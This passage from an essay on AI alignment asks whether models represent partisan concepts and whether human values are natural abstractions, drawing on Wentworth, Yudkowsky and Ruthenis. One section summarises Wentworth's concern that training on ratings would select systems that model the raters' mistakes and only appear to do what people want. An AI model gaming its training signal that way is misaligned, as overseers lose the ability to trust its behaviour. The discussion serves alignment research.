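The first row shows only that each persona approves of its own side. The other two rows are closer to what Oktar's team calls representational misalignment, because they show differences in how ideas are connected. The differences between the two personas were similar in all eight models tested, with an average correlation of 0.84. They also correlated at 0.64 with the differences between simple word models trained separately on liberal and conservative texts.

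The connections also affected the model's answers. When the researchers pushed the activations along one axis, ratings on other axes shifted too. Each persona's own pattern of connections predicted these shifts better (correlations of 0.59 and 0.74) than the other persona's did (0.44 and 0.57).

The partisan texts came from news, podcasts and campaign emails, whose authors are probably more partisan than most voters. Kozlowski and colleagues didn't compare the personas with ordinary liberals and conservatives. They could do so by asking both groups how closely they associate "collective" with "good" and checking whether the personas differ in the same way.

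### Facts about a group or its concepts

All these results fit a more modest explanation, that models have learned many facts about groups without learning the concepts the groups use. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) describes models as having an implicit mapping from signals such as age or income to plausible beliefs and choices. A sociologist can have such a mapping without understanding how a group thinks. She may know that 70% of a sect's members object to a certain haircut but be unable to predict whether they would object to a different one.

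This explanation fits GPT-3's success with strong partisans, its failure with independents, and the stereotype of the book-loving Democrat. It could also explain much of the political direction, since news reports constantly mention politicians together with their party and votes. The changed connections between ideas are harder to explain this way, because a list of each party's policies doesn't show how closely "hard" goes with "good". But a model could have learned those connections from the way partisans write, without being able to use them to judge a new case.

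Changing one detail of a case would help distinguish between the explanations. Suppose the council exempts poor households from the flood-wall charge, which raises its score for ability to pay from −4 to 0 and leaves its score for equal treatment at +4. Ruth's rating should rise by three points, from −2 to +1, and Colin's by one, from +2 to +3. A model that has learned only that people like Ruth oppose flat charges would have no basis for predicting these changes. If a model predicted many such changes correctly for both of them, on subjects where no poll existed, that would be strong evidence that it understood what each of them means by "fair". Russo's team gave their models value profiles, which made the verdicts more varied, but nobody knows whether a model with Ruth's profile would change its verdict in the cases where Ruth would change hers.

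A model could pass this test without holding either view. An atheist who grew up in a religious family may know which remarks her parents would call blasphemous, including remarks nobody has made yet, and see nothing wrong with making them. It's debatable whether she fully shares their concept, since she no longer acts on it. But she can apply it as they do, and more reliably than a devout child who hasn't yet learned the rules.

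A model that can speak for both sides must also answer when it has no assigned persona. With no persona, Llama 3.1 8B's axes for "liberal" and "good" were almost unrelated, which suggests that it did not represent liberal views as better. Yet Kozlowski and colleagues report that it tended to endorse liberal positions and challenge conservative ones.

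## What does disagreement mean for the hope that human values are natural abstractions?

Every model in the studies so far learned from human writing, so it had plenty of opportunity to pick up human opinions. The hope that human values are natural abstractions is much bolder. If it is right, almost any capable learner would come to represent human values, because they belong to the most efficient description of a world with humans in it. Developers of advanced AI would then only have to find the concept of human values in the machine and get the machine to act on it, rather than build the concept from scratch. But if Ruth and Colin can't agree about a flood-wall charge, it isn't obvious what these learners would converge on.

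### A summary that any observer would use

A natural abstraction is a summary of the world so useful for prediction that very different learners would converge on it. *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), by the AI safety researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell, illustrates the idea with a gas in a closed box. Each collision between two molecules multiplies any error in an observer's estimate of their speeds. If it multiplied the error by ten, an observer who knew every speed to twenty decimal places would lose track of the individual molecules after about twenty collisions, which takes a few billionths of a second in ordinary air. But collisions don't change the total energy, the number of molecules or the size of the box. Soon those three numbers are the only information that still helps a physicist, an alien or a superintelligent machine predict the gas.

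Wentworth, in *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, proposes that most human concepts keep the information about one part of the world that is relevant far away from it and drop the rest. The concept "tree" leaves out the position of every cell and keeps what you can learn about other trees from one tree. If the hypothesis is right, a wide range of minds would arrive at roughly this concept of a tree.

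Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, worked out when one learner can be sure of expressing its concepts in another's terms. They assume that two learners make the same predictions but may use different internal variables to do so. Divide what they observe into two parts, such as the left and right halves of the box. The guarantee holds for a summary that meets two conditions:

- Redundancy: either part alone is enough to work out the summary.
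- Mediation: once you know the summary, one part gives no further help in predicting the other.

In the ideal case, either half alone reveals the first learner's summary. Suppose the halves are statistically independent given the second learner's summary. Two independent things can't both reveal the same fact unless it was already settled, so the second learner's summary must already contain the first's. A later version of *Natural Latents* adds a proof that whenever a summary meets the conditions in a looser, probabilistic form, one that meets them strictly also exists.

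### Temperature and average opinion

Temperature reflects the average energy of the molecules' motion, and hardly any molecule has exactly that energy. So an average rating could be a natural abstraction even if nobody holds the average view.

The average rating instead fails because it doesn't mediate. Suppose two random samples of 1,000 people from the same town rate the flood-wall charge. Both samples give nearly the same average, so the average is redundant. But someone who knows only that the average is 0 can still learn a lot about the second sample by looking at the first. If half the first sample chose −4 and half chose +4, the second will look much the same, and if everyone in the first chose 0, nearly everyone in the second will too. A gas is different because its temperature also determines how widely the molecules' energies spread around the mean.

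For opinions, the whole distribution of ratings is the summary that meets both conditions. By Wentworth and Lorell's standard, a learner that has to predict people should therefore come to represent how they disagree, and one that has only the average has missed the natural abstraction. GPT-5, for example, was much better at matching the averages than at predicting how much people's ratings varied.

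### How a predictor might come to contain human values

Wentworth's best-known argument about values, in *Alignment By Default* (2020), begins with an imaginary machine that simulates every molecule in a group of people. The simulation would predict everything they did, so it contains all the information about their values, but no part of it represents those values separately. Similarly, the machine could simulate a forest without having a concept of a tree.

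Real learners can't track every molecule, so they have to summarise. Wentworth points out that many neural networks trained only to predict have a simple internal marker for "tree", sometimes a single artificial neuron. He expects "human" to be a natural abstraction too, and humans to have values in roughly the way trees have branching patterns. He gave about a 70% chance that a broad class of predictive systems would end up with a simple representation of human values.

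The machine must then act on those values, and Wentworth expects most attempts to fail at this step. Developers would train it further on some record of what people want, such as ratings, which is only a proxy for their values. A machine that already had a concept of human values could score well by using it, but it could score even better by modelling how the record was produced, including the raters' mistakes. Wentworth hopes the data will be good enough to steer the machine to its concept of values but too noisy for it to work out the rating process. He warns that no level of data quality may meet both conditions. If the machine has the concept, he gives it only a 10% to 20% chance of ending up acting on those values. His main worry is that repeated trial and error would select systems that only look as if they do what people want. Multiplying the two estimates gives 7% to 14%, in line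 with his overall figure of about 10%, and he suggested perhaps half that for the long run.

Disagreement makes this step harder. If developers train a machine on average ratings, a machine that adopted Ruth's values would miss the average for the flood-wall charge by two points, and so would one that adopted Colin's. A machine that predicted the poll would get it right. Every disputed case in the data therefore rewards the machine for modelling the raters as a crowd rather than adopting anyone's values, unless some compromise between their values happens to fit all the averages.

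The comparison with trees also suggests a weaker claim than the one Wentworth made. Oaks and poplars have different branching patterns, but a learner could still find it natural to describe every tree as having a branching pattern. Likewise, it could find it natural to describe every person as having a set of values, even if people don't all share the same set.

### Values and the things people care about

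Wentworth later narrowed his claim to the inputs to human values, meaning the things people care about, such as people, pain and promises. In a forum exchange, he explained that his 70% was for the natural abstraction hypothesis together with the claim that these inputs are natural abstractions, and he raised it to at least 85%. In another exchange, he said that he was agnostic about whether values themselves are natural abstractions and that the 2020 essay had explained the distinction poorly. The essay gives the 70% for "human values", so readers had good reason to think it applied to values themselves.

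The inputs matter because people want things in the world but think about them in their own categories. A mother wants her child to be safe, not merely to believe that he is. But "child" and "safe" are her concepts, and a list of molecules doesn't contain them. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* argues that a machine meant to pursue human goals would need its own version of such concepts and would have to build its goals out of them, not just keep a record of what humans mean by the words.

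The researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky expects advanced AI to be lethal. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth attributed to him the view that the natural abstraction hypothesis basically fails and an AI's concepts would be alien to us, at least where it matters most. Wentworth gave this view a probability of about 10% to 20% and wrote that if it is true, a 99% chance of doom seems reasonable to him.

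Yudkowsky replied that he wouldn't be surprised if an AI had a concept of electrons, because any learner can find electrons in the world. He expects much larger differences in reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. One of his examples is "easy to understand", since a machine that never experiences effort may have no use for that concept. He also considers human values heavily reflective.

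It is hard to say which concepts are reflective in this sense. When another reader asked for examples, someone listed "apple", "gluon" and "marriage" as concepts that aren't, but a third person objected to "marriage". After a Catholic annulment and a legal divorce, a priest may say a couple was never married, while their neighbours say they were. Both know all the facts, so the boundary seems to depend partly on what each cares about.

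Another commenter replied that anyone who wants to predict people has to keep track of their values, however odd those values are. This separates two claims. The first is that human values are so simple or useful that a distant civilisation would think of them unprompted, as it would think of a sphere. The second is that any mind that deals with humans would need a concept of their values, as it would need a concept of the shape of the human body, which no alien would come up with by chance. The second claim is much easier to believe. It also implies that such minds would have to represent human disagreements, since the average voter's opinion isn't enough to predict an election.

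### Four claims about what is natural

People who hope that human values are natural abstractions may mean different things by it. The table lists four claims and what each predicts.

| What is natural | What an average rating is | What happens on disputed cases | How groups differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human values themselves | An estimate of something everyone is trying to judge | People move closer as they learn and reflect | Through errors, which should shrink |
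| Only the inputs to values | A result that depends on who took part | People describe the case alike but weigh it differently | In their weights, not their categories |
| The range of possible values | One position among many, perhaps an empty one | People divide along a few lines that recur | In ways a few answers make predictable |
| A core common to all groups | A good guide inside the core only | No prediction, since these cases lie outside the core | Hardly at all inside the core |

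One objection to the claim about values themselves is that values vary between cultures. If people, who all have nearly the same kind of brain, can end up with different values, it is hard to see why a machine, which is far less like any of them, would end up with one particular set. Wentworth has called this the main kind of argument that makes him think human values are not a natural abstraction.

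The results from models don't support this claim much either. If capable learners converged on one set of values, the best models should agree with each other on disputed questions. The 25 frontier models that *The Economist* surveyed were far apart, although developers' training choices may explain some of the difference. Defenders can still argue that people would converge if they had all the facts and enough time to think, which one-off ratings can't test.

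The claim about inputs fits the evidence better. In the kidney study, people and models seemed to respond to the same patient features but weighted them differently. In the study of Reddit dilemmas, the values that people and models mentioned most often were nearly the same. But researchers had chosen the features in advance in the first study, and a language model had picked out the values in the second.

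A harder problem is that people sometimes disagree about the inputs. Both sides of the abortion dispute care about persons, but they can agree on every biological fact about a fetus and still disagree about whether it is a person. "Person" is probably the most important input, and in this case its boundary is as contested as the judgments that depend on it. Translations of words for animals and tools also matched relatively poorly in the comparison of 41 languages, so even the categories people use to describe a case may differ between cultures.

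If the range of possible values is natural, a learner would discover a limited number of ways in which values can differ and describe each person or group by where they fall on each. A finite set of abstractions could cover infinitely many moralities, just as one number covers infinitely many possible temperatures. A forum commenter objected that no finite set could do this because there are infinitely many valid moralities, but their infinite number alone doesn't rule it out. The claim depends on how many separate numbers it takes to describe a morality, and it would fail if every unfamiliar culture required new ones.

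The Inglehart–Welzel map captures much of how countries differ with two dimensions, which suggests that a few numbers can summarize much of the variation in values. But the map is based on ten survey questions that researchers selected, and its method will find two leading dimensions in almost any data. The political direction inside language models has a similar weakness, because most of its accuracy could come from separating politicians by party.

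Another test of this claim is whether people can pick up each other's concepts. In Wentworth's example, people who have never seen snow probably have no concept of it, but they will immediately recognise it as a distinct thing when they visit somewhere snowy. His quick test for a natural abstraction is whether people can usually work out what someone means from a few examples, without a definition. A researcher could show Colin five taxes that Ruth calls fair and five that she calls unfair, then ask him to predict her verdict on others. If he could, he would have grasped her standard even though he rejects it.

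Many easy cases support the claim about a common core. Nearly everyone condemns shaking a baby, and so do models. But most raters in these studies were Americans, and psychologists wrote many of the scenarios to be clear. A core that all human groups share might also be natural only for humans. People have similar bodies, long childhoods and a dependence on one another, so universal agreement among them could be like their universal liking for sugar. Wentworth guesses that niceness and cooperation are more likely to be natural abstractions than human values as a whole. He isn't very confident, and he accepts that the human versions may be natural only in a world made up mostly of human minds.

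### Pizza, seafood and fair taxes

One argument for optimism is that people who disagree about particular things may want the same thing at a more general level. Thane Ruthenis, in *How Would an Utopia-Maximizer Look Like?*, imagines a pizza-lover who hates seafood so much that its existence offends him, and a seafood-lover who feels the same about pizza. Neither can have a perfect world without ruining the other's, but both would be fairly happy in a world where everyone can eat what they find tasty and nobody has to go near the food they hate. Ruthenis hypothesizes that most human preferences converge in this way at a high enough level, perhaps on something like human flourishing. He argues that general descriptions have fewer variables than detailed ones, so many conflicting preferences about details must correspond to the same general preference.

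In the replies, he offers a model with six possible states of the world, a to f. States a, b and c belong to a general state x, and d, e and f belong to a general state y. One person prefers a to b and b to c, another has the reverse preferences, and both think that d, e and f are far worse. So they agree in general terms that x is better than y.

Suppose the first person rates the six states 10, 9, 8, 0, 0 and 0, and the second rates them 8, 9, 10, 0, 0 and 0. Their ratings correlate at 0.97 across all six states, but at −1 across a, b and c. Their agreement about the terrible states is real, and it would matter a great deal if d were a serious possibility. But once everyone has ruled those states out, the two people rank the remaining options in opposite order.

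A reader objected that people can agree on a general description and still disagree about what falls under it. For example, everyone would rather make the world good than bad, but this shared preference will never lead two people to the same action if they sort the possible outcomes into "good" and "bad" in opposite ways. Ruthenis answered that "good" and "bad" aren't objective states of the world, so they couldn't be the groups of states that people choose between. Under the natural abstraction hypothesis, the facts determine how detailed states group together, and people only choose which group they prefer.

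That answer works well for "food" but less well for "fair". Someone who loathes seafood will still admit that it is food, because people can eat and digest it. Ruth would call the steeply rising income tax fair, but Colin wouldn't admit that it is a fair tax he happens to dislike. They share the category "tax" and the same considerations, but they disagree about which taxes are fair, much as people disagree about which foods are tasty.

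People can live with different ideas of "tasty" because each can order a different meal. Ruthenis suggests something similar for whole worlds, in which everyone gets a safe garden of their own. But many moral disputes are about arrangements that people have to share, such as the town's one flood wall and how to pay for it.

A related argument is that people couldn't disagree about liberty unless they shared some concept of it. Hare made this argument about "good", and Plunkett and Sundell's reply applies here too. Oscar and Callie need to taste the same chili to argue about whether it is spicy, but they don't need to share a threshold for "spicy". The argument therefore supports common inputs more than common values. Even for inputs the evidence is limited, because human cultures have influenced each other for centuries and so didn't discover their concepts independently.

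### What people call good and what they want

In *Human Values ≠ Goodness* (2025), Wentworth distinguishes people's values from the shared concept of goodness, which affects how to read the rating studies. He argues that the shared concept consists of the messages people spread about what others should value, such as not stealing, obeying rules and cleaning up after oneself. A person's values, in his sense, are whatever she feels drawn to when she imagines it. The two overlap, especially on love, but can conflict. For example, many societies have condemned men's attraction to other men as bad, which left gay men ashamed or in hiding but did little to change what they wanted.

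If Wentworth is right, people's ethical ratings of acts mostly reflect the messages they have absorbed. A model that matches those ratings has learned the messages too, which is unsurprising because they appear throughout its training text. The messages also meet the redundancy condition unusually well, since a learner could work out that stealing is wrong from parents alone, teachers alone or children's books alone. A person's private longings may not appear in any of these sources. Goodness in this sense could therefore be a natural abstraction of a society even if its members' values aren't, although two political camps that spread different messages would give a learner two versions of it.

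Commenters doubted that the line is so clear. One described a twelve-year-old who loves a style of clothes because older girls wear it. She got the preference from others, but she does want the clothes. Wentworth agreed that the clothes would count among her values if the style itself attracts her and not just the hope of being liked. Another commenter values helping sick friends but feels only annoyance at the thought of doing their shopping. He thinks a value is a principle he endorses on reflection, and that feelings are a poor guide to it. On that view, a careful moral rating could be better evidence of someone's values than their longings.

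### Agreement by imitation

If two students working separately give the same unusual answer in an exam, the question may naturally lead to that answer. Their agreement is not evidence of this if one copied from the other. Language models are like the student who copied, because they learned how people use "fair" from an enormous number of human-written sentences containing the word.

Agreement between a model and human raters may be only weak evidence that a concept is a natural abstraction. In German, for example, the word for spoon is masculine, the word for fork is feminine and the word for knife is neuter. German speakers agree on this almost perfectly, far more than they agree about fairness, and a language model trained on German text will agree with them. But an independent learner who studied cutlery would not discover that forks are feminine. The genders are a convention, which the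 model learns because it helps predict German sentences.

The same could be true of a moral concept, and a high correlation with human ratings wouldn't reveal it. Suppose someone thinks fairness is equally likely to be a natural abstraction or a convention. She gives a model trained on human text a 95% chance of matching the average human rating if fairness is natural and a 90% chance if it is a convention. If she learns that a model matches, she should raise her probability that fairness is natural from 50% to 0.475/(0.475 + 0.45), or about 51%.

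Agreement between different models adds little evidence, since developers train them on much of the same text. The networks that learned to recognise trees are better evidence, because human opinions don't determine what trees look like. Still, the objection doesn't show that values are conventional, since children learn the word "dog" from other people too, and dogs are as good a candidate for a natural abstraction as any. A failure to match human ratings would have been more informative than success, because if a model had read millions of arguments about fairness and still couldn't apply the word to new cases as any group of people does, it would be hard to believe that a learner without those arguments would find the concept.

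### What would count as evidence

A convincing test needs learners that haven't read what people say about right and wrong. Wentworth and Lorell describe a suitable method for physical concepts in *The Plan − 2025 Update*. Researchers would train several kinds of network on images or video of the physical world, then check whether the networks represent the same things in similar ways. Wentworth and Lorell say this side of their work is still wide open, and they mostly discuss systems such as gases and electronic circuits. *Natural abstractions*, an entry in an online review of AI safety research, estimates that only the equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers are working on the problem.

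Critics of the 2025 update doubt that success with gases would carry over to values. One expects concepts like love and humour to be natural for humans but less so for AIs, because these concepts depend on how a mind is built. Another thinks the theory covers only toy cases and that values are spread messily across the whole mind, so there is no single place where a researcher could find or replace them.

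To extend the method to values, researchers could train a network on records of what people do, such as payments, queues and silent video, with no moral language. They would then give it a few labelled examples of a standard of fairness and measure how many it needed before it could apply the standard to new taxes. A network that already represents something close to the standard should need very few. The four claims make different predictions about five standards:

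| Standard to learn | Values themselves | Only the inputs | The range of values | A common core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one people would agree on after reflection | Fastest | Fast | Fast | Fast on undisputed taxes |
| Ruth's | Slower | Fast | Fast | Fast on undisputed taxes |
| Colin's | Slower | Fast | Fast | Fast on undisputed taxes |
| Taxes are fairer the more they burden the poor | Slow | Fast | Slow | Slow |
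| Taxes are fair if the council collects them on a Tuesday | Slow | Slow | Slow | Slow |

The standard that praises taxes for burdening the poor is the most useful for separating the claim about inputs from the claim about the range of values. It uses a consideration that Ruth and Colin both recognise, but in a way that hardly anyone would accept. A network that had learned only the inputs should learn this standard as easily as Ruth's, while one that had also learned how human values vary should have much more difficulty. The top row is the hardest to test, because nobody knows what people would agree on after reflection, or whether they would agree at all. Average ratings could stand in for that agreement only if most disagreement is error, which is disputed.

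Even silent records contain moral judgments. Video shows who gets punished and who gets thanked, and a network could learn a good deal about fairness from that. Training on such records would be a fair test of whether any mind that deals with humans would form a concept of their values, but not of whether a mind that had never met humans would. To test that, researchers would need learners with no human data, such as simulated agents that have to divide food or territory. If agents in many different simulated worlds came to treat equal shares or past effort as important, at least some of what Ruth and Colin care about would not be peculiar to humans. But the researchers would have to choose the worlds carefully, since agents rewarded for sharing equally will learn to do so.
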